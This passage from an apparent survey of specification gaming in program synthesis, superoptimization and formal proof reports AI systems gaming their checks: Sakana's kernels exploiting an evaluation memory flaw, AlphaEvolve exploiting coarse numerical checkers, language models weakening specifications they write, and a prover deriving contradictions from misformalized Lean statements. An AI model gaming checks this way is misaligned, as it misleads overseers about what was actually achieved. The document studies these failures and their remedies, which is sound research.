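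The running-time term rewards programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Suppose one instruction in the target matters for only one input in a thousand. The chance that 32 random tests all miss it is 97%. If they do, deleting the instruction adds no wrong bits and saves time, so the wrong program scores better than the right one. Once the solver has supplied a counterexample, the same deletion might save 3 points of running time but add 16 points for wrong bits, so the right program scores better.

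Schkufza and colleagues do not report how often rewrites that passed the tests failed the solver's check. They say only that the number of failures needed to build a reliable set of tests was "quite low", which fits Massalin's experience.

The cost function can also trap the search near a wrong program. One benchmark task was to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. Its cost is very low, but no series of small improvements leads from it to a correct program. The zero program resembles the empty list, but it fails the tests, so STOKE never accepted it as a solution. STOKE could not build a solution from scratch for this task or for two others in a set of 25. All three had a simple wrong program with a similarly low cost. STOKE instead improved the original code for these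 tasks and did about as well as an ordinary compiler.

### Loops and floating-point arithmetic

The original STOKE could not handle loops because its solver compared fixed sequences of instructions. Churchill, Sharma and colleagues added two verifiers in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (2017). A bounded verifier, which can miss errors, guided the search, and a sound verifier determined whether to accept the result. STOKE's tests and solver had the same two roles.

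Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate decimal numbers, is harder to verify. In *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2014) allowed rewrites to lose some precision and obtained versions of Intel's numeric routines that ran up to six times faster. Someone had to decide how much error was acceptable, because the specification no longer required exact equivalence.

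In a small student project, *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, Schaap found that STOKE's rewrite of the sign function returned 1 for an input of 0.0. Zero was one of the first inputs Massalin tried on the same function. STOKE draws its test inputs at random unless the user specifies otherwise, and a random pattern of bits will almost never be exactly zero, so its tests can miss this error. The rewrite also wasn't significantly faster than the original.

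### Requiring a proof

Souper, a superoptimizer for the LLVM compiler framework, accepts a rewrite only if a solver proves it equivalent to the original code. Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe Souper in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*. It first looks for a constant or an existing value that could replace a computation, then for a one-instruction replacement, and so on. They also cross-checked its results with Alive, a separate verifier with its own formal account of what LLVM instructions mean. Before Microsoft adopted 40 of Souper's suggestions for its Visual C++ compiler, an engineer generalized each one and verified it with Alive.

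Hand-written optimizations can fail this kind of check too. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a successor, Alive2, on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs. Their work also led to eight patches to LLVM's language reference, which is part of the specification.

The proofs did not stop programs from breaking. Several programs in SPEC, a standard benchmark suite, misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers switched off its use of undefined behaviour (operations to which the language assigns no meaning). Some of LLVM's tests failed even with that switched off. Apart from bugs in Souper itself, Sasnauskas and colleagues identified three causes:

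- The solver was wrong once, and its developers quickly fixed it.
- Some programs contained undefined behaviour that LLVM happened to compile harmlessly.
- Some of LLVM's own optimizations had introduced undefined behaviour into correct programs, again without visible harm until Souper ran.

The second and third causes support the strength view. In each case, the program and the language rules stayed the same, and the flaw caused a failure only with the stronger optimizer. A better equivalence proof would not have helped with the second cause, because the rewrites were correct under the rules the proof used.

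Souper proved that its rewrites were equivalent to the code they replaced, but its cost function did not guarantee that they were faster. A version of the Clang compiler built with Souper was 4.4% smaller than the ordinary one but about 2% slower, for reasons the researchers did not know.

### Undefined behaviour in C

The same problem occurs in ordinary compilers on a much larger scale. The C standard leaves many operations undefined, including dividing by zero, reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing), and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. This lets compilers produce fast code without checking for each case.

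Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, state the resulting specification precisely. A compiler may replace program P with program P′ if, for every input, one of these holds:

- P and P′ produce the same result without undefined behaviour.
- P has undefined behaviour, in which case P′ may do anything.

The second condition accepts every program on the inputs it covers, and programmers often write safety checks for exactly those inputs. Suppose a program writes `len` bytes into memory starting at address `buf`. If `len` is huge, the sum `buf + len` can wrap around to a small number and pass the test for the end of the buffer. A cautious programmer therefore adds the check `buf + len < buf`. But C leaves pointer overflow undefined, so the widely used compiler gcc can treat the check as always false and delete it. Wang and colleagues found similar checks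 in the Linux kernel, the Chromium browser and the Python interpreter.

The Linux kernel once read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior in C, so gcc treated the pointer as non-null and removed the check. A bug that would normally have caused a crash instead let an attacker gain higher privileges.

The compiled program is a solution the programmer did not intend. It follows the standard and runs slightly faster, but it lacks a check that someone deliberately wrote.

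### Newer compilers and higher optimization levels

Wang and colleagues tested six such checks on 16 versions of 12 compilers, and every version deleted at least one check. For gcc and clang, they also compared older releases with newer ones.

| Compiler | Released | Checks deleted, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| gcc 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| gcc 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| gcc 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
| gcc 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |
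| clang 1.0 | 2009 | 1 |
| clang 3.3 | 2013 | 3 |

The total rose with each release, but the results for individual checks varied. The 2006 version of gcc deleted the null-pointer check, the 2007 version kept it, and the 2013 version deleted it again. The 2007 version deleted the pointer-overflow check even at its lowest optimization level, while the 2013 version did so only at level O2 and above. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to a new analysis in gcc 4 that works out which values a variable can take. Compilers had also begun to use facts about library functions, such as the rule that an absolute value is never negative.

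Optimization levels give a cleaner comparison, because the compiler and the program stay the same and only the amount of optimization changes. With 16 compiler versions and six checks, there are 96 combinations. Counting each deletion from the lowest level at which it appears, and assuming it persists at higher levels, gives these totals:

| Optimization level | Combinations in which the compiler deletes the check |
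|---|---|
| O0 (lowest) | 4 of 96 |
| O1 | 14 of 96 |
| O2 (usual for released software) | 30 of 96 |
| O3 | 33 of 96 |

This is some of the most direct evidence for the strength view in any formal setting, but it does not show what share of a compiler's changes are unintended. Wang and colleagues chose the six checks as examples of code that compilers might delete, and compilers make many other changes that nobody minds. More optimization clearly produces more unintended deletions, but harmless changes may increase just as fast.

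The same researchers built a tool called Stack to find vulnerable code before a compiler deletes it. Stack simplifies a program twice, first without taking advantage of undefined behaviour and then with it, and reports any code that disappears only the second time. It found such code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++ code.

Stack can also identify flaws that existing compilers are too weak to exploit. It produced 68 reports for the Postgres database. Developers fixed 9 after the researchers showed that these flaws could crash the server, and at least one commercial compiler already deleted the code in another 29. Four were harmless. Wang and colleagues call the other 26 time bombs, checks that worked only because none of the compilers they surveyed could yet delete them. If a future compiler's analysis is as strong as Stack's, these checks will fail even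 though the program hasn't changed.

### Who should fix the code

Compiler writers reply that the standard allows these deletions and that programmers should fix their broken code. They also argue that many valuable optimizations, such as removing needless null checks and streamlining loops, depend on the same rules, and that a compiler cannot easily tell which checks the programmer needs. In one Linux example, deleting a null check was harmless because the calling code had already ensured that the pointer was not null, but inside the function that check looks much like one that prevents an attack.

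This reply is right about what the standard permits, but it is about who is to blame. Anyone who makes it concedes that the specification accepts programs that programmers do not want. Wang and colleagues agree that programmers should avoid undefined behaviour, but they also fault compilers for being too aggressive. For some overflow checks, a compiler could instead use the processor's built-in overflow signal, which would be efficient and which the standard also permits. Programmers can also tell gcc to give signed overflow a defined meaning. This brings the specification closer to what they want but makes the code slower, and gcc had no such option for division or oversized shifts.

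Postgres shows how hard the repairs can be even for experts. Dividing the most negative 64-bit integer by −1 gives a result too large to store, and the developers checked for this only after the division. They had tested this case in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK", probably because they used a 32-bit machine, where the division did not crash. Wang and colleagues proposed comparing the inputs directly with the two dangerous values, but the developers insisted on negating the first number and checking whether its sign had changed, which itself relies on undefined overflow. Their check became one of the 26 time bombs. This counts against relying on review, because the developers knew which flaw they were fixing and still wrote another of the same kind.

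### Language models that optimize GPU code

Language models now search for faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). KernelBench, a benchmark released in 2025, contains 250 tasks written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and for each one a model has to write a faster GPU program, called a kernel. The benchmark runs the kernel and the original on random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a tolerance, and times both. Unlike STOKE, it has no solver to check the kernels that pass.

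In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon reran a kernel listed as about 150 times faster and found it was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and the company tightened the evaluation.

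In this case the checker was unsound, and ranking by speed made the damage worse by favouring kernels that skipped the computation. The ranking also made the problem easier to notice, because a 150-fold speed-up is suspicious. A kernel that skipped a tenth of the work and ran 10% faster would have looked like an ordinary improvement.

At least one KernelBench task also had an unfaithful specification. The task multiplies two matrices, reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the average of that single value, which is the value itself, so the output is always zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is equivalent to the original and would pass even a perfect equivalence check. For a compiler user this would be a good optimization, and Souper also replaces computations with constants. But the benchmark's designers wanted to know whether a model could write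 fast matrix code, so for them the same kernel is an unintended solution.

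## Program synthesis from examples and logical specifications

A superoptimizer can use the original program as its specification. Program synthesis has no original program, so the author has to describe the wanted behaviour with examples or a logical formula. Examples leave the behaviour on most inputs unspecified, as tests do in program repair. A formula can cover every input, but it may still differ from what its author wanted.

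### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Checking a formula on every input is slow, so many synthesizers search against a short list of examples and consult a solver only when they have a promising candidate. The method is called counterexample-guided synthesis, and it runs in a loop:

1. The synthesizer proposes a program that fits all the examples collected so far. At first there are none.
2. The solver looks for an input on which the program violates the formula.
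3. If no such input exists, the synthesizer returns the program. Otherwise it adds the failing input and a correct output to the examples, and starts again.

STOKE's solver supplied new tests in much the same way.

Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The formula requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. A synthesizer that tries shorter expressions first starts with x, which fails on (0, 1), and then tries y, which fails on (1, 0). If the author allows only variables and `if` expressions that compare them, the next candidate that fits both examples is correct. If the author also allows addition, the synthesizer proposes x + y before reaching that program, because x + y is shorter and gives 1 on both examples. It then needs a third counterexample, such as (1, 1), to rule out x + y.

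The expression x + y fits the examples but violates the formula, so the solver rejects it. Spurious candidates like this only take up time and are not unintended solutions. But if the author had supplied only the two examples, x + y would have been accepted as a solution, even though the author didn't intend it.

### Richer grammars

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured how the grammar, the set of allowed expressions, affects this loop. They ran five synthesizers on 180 tasks with six grammars, each containing the one before. Each task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds before a loop starts, stays true after every pass, and is strong enough to prove that the program does what it should. The smallest grammar allowed only equalities. The larger ones added inequalities, then addition and subtraction, and eventually arbitrary integer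 arithmetic.

Under a 30-minute limit, every synthesizer failed with a larger grammar on some tasks that it had solved with a smaller one. Adding multiplication by a constant to the grammar made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 such tasks. But some tasks need a richer grammar, so the total number of failures first fell and then rose as the grammars grew.

A larger grammar could slow the search because it contains more candidates overall or because more of them are spurious. To separate these effects, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds of the loop in their tool LoopInvGen and compared successful runs on the same task with different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65% of these pairs. Among the slower pairs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67%, rose in 27% and fell in 6%, so most of the slowdown came from the size of the search space. The comparison excludes failed runs, which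 may include the worst cases of overfitting.

On one task, LoopInvGen slowed down as its grammar grew. It needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with inequalities, 57 rounds and 2.5 seconds once it could multiply by constants, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the largest grammar. The last two runs found the same invariant.

### A limit from counting

Padhi and colleagues also proved that no synthesizer of this kind can avoid the problem entirely. Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs, both finite, and let the grammar express k different functions from X to Y. A deterministic synthesizer's next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has seen. The number of possible histories with at most m counterexamples is

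t = Σ |X|! · |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m.

The synthesizer can propose at most one function per history. If k is greater than t, it never proposes some function within m counterexamples, so it fails on a specification that only that function satisfies. A different synthesizer could propose that function on its first attempt, so the theorem does not show that any task is hard for all synthesizers.

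There are 16 functions from two bits to one bit, with |X| = 4 and |Y| = 2. With at most one counterexample, there are 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 histories. If the grammar can express ten or more of the functions, every deterministic synthesizer needs a second counterexample for at least one of them.

A further theorem is that enlarging the grammar never reduces the number of spurious candidates that fit a given set of examples, because the larger grammar still contains all the old candidates. This result is weaker than the strength view needs. The larger grammar may also contain more correct programs, and the theorem does not determine which group grows faster.

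### Searching small grammars first

The first remedy, PLearn, runs a copy of the synthesizer on each grammar in parallel and returns the first solution any copy finds. PLearn tended to fail less often as the largest available grammar grew. The second remedy, hybrid enumeration, has a similar effect but uses a single search, which tries small expressions from simple grammars early and never tries the same expression twice. With the largest grammar, PLearn typically used about 5.5 times as much computing time as hybrid enumeration. On the invariant tasks from a 2018 synthesis competition, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 tasks in 429 seconds. The winning entry, a tuned version of the same tool, solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

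Both remedies keep the large search space but change the order in which the synthesizer explores it. Prophet's results in program repair also depended heavily on search order. When the specification consists only of examples, the order affects both which program the user receives and how long the search takes. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh in which a synthesizer that searched progressively richer grammars needed far fewer examples to find programs that generalized to unseen data.

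### Controllers that break the assumption

The synthesizers above can run out of time before finding a program, even when one exists. The standard solvers for reactive synthesis are complete, so given enough time they either build an accepted solution or prove that there is none. No search can be stronger than this if strength is measured by whether it finds an accepted solution.

A reactive system, such as a lift or a traffic light, runs indefinitely and responds to an environment it does not control. Few controllers can handle every possible environment, so the specification usually has the form "assumption → guarantee", which requires the controller to deliver the guarantee if the environment behaves as assumed. An implication is also true whenever its first half is false, so a controller can meet the specification by making the assumption fail.

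*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which a controller must meet a guarantee only if an assumption about its environment holds. The assumption is that requests keep coming forever, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before sending another. The guarantee is that every request receives a grant in the next step. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification. After the first request, the environment can only send another without a grant or stay silent forever. Both violate the assumption, so the guarantee no longer has to hold.

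Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour in a solver called slugs. Their example is a maze of two rows and three columns. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and a moving obstacle is assumed to keep visiting the other two. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so both must cross through the middle column. The designer wants the robot to wait until the obstacle has cleared the middle and then cross. The controller from slugs instead parks the robot permanently in the obstacle's lower left corner or in the middle passage. The obstacle can then no longer keep visiting both of its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own.

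### Repairing the specification or the solver

Slugs handles a widely used class of specifications called GR(1), whose rules already exclude some of these tricks. The rules distinguish safety conditions, which forbid something from ever happening, from liveness conditions, which require something to happen eventually or again and again. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out a controller that never grants when the guarantee requires a grant "in the next step", because the controller misses that deadline before the environment has violated an assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant "eventually", the trick works again, because there is no moment at which the controller has violated the guarantee.

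Majumdar and colleagues added a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that the environment must still have some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions after every possible finite history. They compared the standard algorithm with their own on mazes of several sizes. In a second version of each maze, the obstacle could jump over the robot and move two cells at a time, so the robot could not block it. The table gives the number of states in the resulting controllers for three of the five sizes.

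| Maze (columns × rows) | Obstacle can be blocked: standard | Obstacle can be blocked: repaired | Obstacle cannot be blocked: standard | Obstacle cannot be blocked: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 | 6,000 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 | 15,465 |

In all five maze sizes where the robot could block the obstacle, the standard algorithm returned a controller that did so. The repaired algorithm found a cooperative controller for each size, so a better solution always existed. Complete search therefore did not protect against the gap in the specification. The mazes came from an example built to show the problem, so the result does not estimate how often it happens elsewhere.

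The blocking controllers were also far smaller. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard controller had 64 states when it could block the obstacle and 3,926 when it had to perform the intended task. A preference for small controllers would favour the unintended ones, just as a preference for short programs favours the empty list.

This repair took more work than adding the permutation clause to the sorting specification. Whether the robot has blocked the obstacle depends on what the obstacle could have done, which a record of a single run doesn't show. No additional GR(1) condition can express the requirement, so Majumdar and colleagues had to change the solver. The new algorithm was about ten times slower on the original mazes. Even with it, the robot may block an obstacle that has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right, because the requirement is only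 that some route stays open in the model.

An environment can also break an assumption without any help from the controller. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st appears, the specification no longer demands anything, and a synthesized controller might stop serving every plane. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the proposed repairs for both problems and argued that each falls short somewhere. Four of them are:

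| Repair | What it requires | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption compatibility | The environment can keep its assumptions whatever the controller does | Excludes many reasonable assumptions |
| Robust synthesis | Small breaches of the assumption cause only small breaches of the guarantee | Considers only the worst-case environment |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | The controller works with any partner that meets its own specification | May have no solution even where two particular components could cooperate |
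| Rational synthesis | The tool also proposes an optimal strategy for every other component | Promises nothing if a component follows a different strategy |

A designer can also look for the flaw before synthesis. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a way to compute the positions from which a system could falsify its safety assumptions, so the designer can compare them with expectations.

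### Language models that write code and proofs

For ordinary programs, language models can now write code together with a proof that it meets a specification. Common choices of language are Dafny and Verus, which pass most of the proof work to a solver, and Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. In the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so these rates are only a rough guide to how hard the languages are relative to each other. Some of the successes were trivial programs that met weak specifications.

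If the model also writes the specification, the proof shows only that the code and the specification agree, and the model can produce agreement by weakening the specification. For code that computes the absolute value of x, the specification "the result is at least zero" is easy to prove, but a program that always returns zero would also meet it. The specification "true" is even easier to prove because every program meets it.

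*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus and uses the successful translations as examples for later ones. Accepting a trivial specification would therefore make more of them likely, so the system filters translations in three ways. Fixed rules reject known ways of skipping a proof, a language model compares the translated specification with the original, and another model tries to write a trivial program that meets the translated specification. If that model succeeds, the system discards the translation. Even if it fails, the specification may still be weak, because a stronger search might find a trivial program.

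*Re:Form* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning to write Dafny specifications for existing code. If the verifier were the only source of reward, the specification "true" would score as well as a precise one. The training therefore also rewards specifications that are at least as strong as a reference version, meaning that they apply to at least as many inputs and guarantee at least as much about the output. In the absolute-value example, the reference would also require the result to equal x or −x, so the weaker specification would not earn this additional reward. This solution works only where a good reference already exists, which is seldom the case for new software.

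In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the auditing models compared specifications with the original request instead of a reference specification, and they flagged only a handful of roughly 3,000 as weak. That rate is much lower than the 9% that Bursuc and colleagues found by hand. The difference could come from better specifications or more lenient reviewers.

### AlphaEvolve and approximate checkers

Some mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points, and a program that scores candidates quickly may check only some of those points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes. A grid ten times finer would catch it, but −sin²(1000πx) would still pass.

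In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report exploits of this kind by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly uses a language model to modify programs and keeps those that score well. They tried it on 67 mathematical problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. These flaws included checkers that replaced a global condition, such as positivity, with a discrete approximation, and unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up.

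In the first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for shifts t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of ∫ |f(x)| dx. Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and received an impossibly high score.

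The proven ceiling made these exploits easy to recognize, but a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a new record. AlphaEvolve builds on its highest-scoring candidates, so one successful exploit can dominate the rest of a run.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. They used this set-up for the related problems, where it improved on all the previous bounds. It limits the search to functions that a finite check can evaluate exactly. When f is constant on equal intervals, the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the interval width, so its smallest value occurs at one of those shifts.

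They handled other problems differently:

- For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they compared a fast checker that used rounded decimal arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. They describe the fast one as leaky.
- For polynomials whose size should stay nearly constant around a circle, they sampled relatively few points during the search and checked the finished polynomials on a finer grid.
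- For the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one, they accepted arrangements with a tiny numerical error, then used a mathematical result to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. This raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

The advantage of the second and third methods is that the search never optimized against the final check, so it could not adapt to that check's flaws.

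A surprisingly good score can be genuine rather than an exploit. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. When they inspected the polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of their requirement that the roots sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two inequalities they conjectured from the corrected results.

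In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on three open problems and revised the scoring between runs. He ran about ten experiments per problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days, and found that several short runs were essential for closing unintended loopholes. In all three problems, relabelling an object should not change the answer, but a program can evolve to exploit particular labels. He therefore tested each candidate on several random relabellings and typically used the worst score.

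In one problem, complete solutions were so rare that strict pass-or-fail scoring would have given the search nothing to improve on, so he added credit for partial progress. He also had to review runs that typically produced more than 5,000 candidates each, and he relied on summaries written by a language model to spot mistakes and decide what to change next.

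## Theorem proving when the formal statement is wrong

AlphaEvolve could exploit checkers that tested a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. A formal proof, by contrast, has to cover every case. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if the steps establish the stated theorem. Bugs in the surrounding software have occasionally let invalid proofs through, but a prover can return an unintended solution even when all the software works correctly.

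Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the textbook exercise or conjecture it was translated from. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it even though that proof solves the wrong problem.

### How a translation goes wrong

When a translator leaves out a condition, the effect depends on which one. Leaving out a condition on what is given makes a theorem harder to prove, or false, because it must then hold in more cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a competition problem that asks for a proof that the pairs among 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 coincide there is only one midpoint.

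Leaving out a condition on what the prover has to find makes a theorem easier to prove. In another exercise, the prover has to find a prime p for which a group of 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup. The Lean version did not require p to be prime, so p = 1 is a trivial solution.

Some omissions do no harm, and even experts auditing a formal statement can misjudge what an omission does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version leaves out the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this requirement, but the theorem holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

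Number types cause subtler errors. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and include no negative numbers, but subtraction still has to return something, so 2 − 3 gives 0. Suppose a and b are positive whole numbers, M is the set of all values of a² + 1, and N is the set of all values of b² − 4b + 5. An exercise in the FormalMath benchmark asks how the two sets are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, setting b = a + 2 produces every member of M, and b = 2 produces 1, which is not in M. So N contains M and is larger. The benchmark's Lean version states this with natural numbers, and the subtraction stops at zero:

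| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Setting a = 1 shows that M contains 2, but the smallest number in Lean's version of N is 5, so the formal statement is false. The reverse inclusion, that M contains N, is true. The Lean formula looks just like the one in the exercise, so a reader who does not think about number types will probably miss the error.

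Including zero among the natural numbers can also make a theorem's assumptions contradictory. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version includes n = 0. Lean defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because no sequence can satisfy its assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

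Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a proof in which a model did this. A problem in the CombiBench benchmark, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word that repeats with smallest period N. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The model used this to derive a contradiction in a few lines and conclude the theorem. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

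### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,300 statements from five benchmarks in 13 variants, which produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about code that might be wrong, such as 1,518 divisions where the checker could not show that the divisor was never zero. A machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem, backed 398 of the findings.

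Of those 398 certified findings, 199 are axioms declared in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. These axioms let a prover assume a fact without proving it, which is a serious flaw in a test but does not make the theorem's statement wrong. The other 199 findings affect at most 2% of the statements, and the total counts different copies of the same benchmark separately.

The true error rate is probably higher, because no automatic check of this kind can detect a coherent statement with the wrong meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Of these, 1,642 are unsolved conjectures. A closer audit of 100 of the other statements, using manual review and language models, found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible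 to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations across the whole collection. Of these, 252 arose in translation, typically from a wrong quantifier, a dropped hypothesis or an overlooked Lean convention. In another 23 the source had left a convention unstated, and in 16 the source itself was wrong. The risk of misformalization also depends on the subject. It is relatively low in *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, because the statements mostly use integers and elementary operations. Statements in other fields can rest on long chains of definitions, as OpenAI's result on Connes's conjecture did. Integer problems still carry some risk, because they are the ones where subtraction is most likely to stop at zero.

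### Effects on scores

Misformalizations can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements with certified faults that had made them unprovable. The provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Weakened statements raise scores instead. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, replacing weakened statements with corrected ones lowered the provers' pass rates, though the researchers give no figures for the drop. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so their effects may cancel and leave a total that looks accurate.

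An unprovable statement produces no unintended solutions if the prover can only submit proofs. In the notation used earlier, u and c are both zero, however strong the prover is. But for open conjectures, the checker usually accepts disproofs too, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. A false translation of a true conjecture then has an easy disproof, so every fault that makes a statement false becomes a possible exploit.

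### Erdős Problem 124

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave one of them, Problem 124, to Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, using the Lean statement from the Formal Conjectures collection. Aristotle proved that statement without help, and news spread that an AI system had solved a problem open for 30 years.

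On 30 November, in a thread on the Lean community's chat forum titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suspected an issue with the formal version and said that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right. Bloom later replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that Erdős had asked two versions of it.

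The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof did not seem to apply to it. Erdős published the easier version on his own, in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The easier version had a short solution and was about as hard as a competition problem, and Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it.

Later accounts differ on what went wrong. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a misformalization that was weaker than what Erdős intended. Bloom had allowed that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but he called this "pure speculation" and gave some weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it, so Erdős may have meant to ask the easier question.

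*Formal Conjectures* reports that there was also a different translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis that the Lean statement at first included. Aristotle could have used this hypothesis to make the task easier, but its proof did not use it.

"Exploitation" is probably the wrong word, because the best available evidence is that Aristotle proved something Erdős had asked about, and the one known error in the Lean statement played no role. The word would fit if Erdős had meant the harder version. The people who announced the result overestimated its importance.

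The case is encouraging for the review view but not typical. Three hours is fast, but it required the person who maintains the list of problems, responding to a result that had already attracted public attention. Before that, the easier version had been in print since 1997 without anyone pointing out that it was easy.

### Erdős Problem 728

In the next prominent case, the informal problem itself was unclear. The question in Erdős Problem 728 is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, both products are n! b!, so the condition always holds, and the gap equals b, which can be any size. Erdős must have meant to exclude such cases, but the stated problem lacked a condition that did so.

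Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts what followed. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem. Participants on Bloom's website discussed what Erdős had meant, agreed on a version, and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

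The final theorem keeps a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n for a small constant ε, which excludes the trivial case. It shows that the gap can lie between any two constant multiples of log n for infinitely many choices of a, b and n. Barreto confirmed that nobody had given the system a mathematical idea. People contributed the specification, and the same system met it within two days after they settled it.

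Lean simplified this discussion because nobody had to ask whether the proof was valid. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) didn't have that advantage when they used Google's Gemini to evaluate 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's website. Gemini screened solutions in ordinary language, and human experts judged those that remained. The experts had to decide both whether each argument was correct and whether it answered the question.

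### Do stronger provers exploit more?

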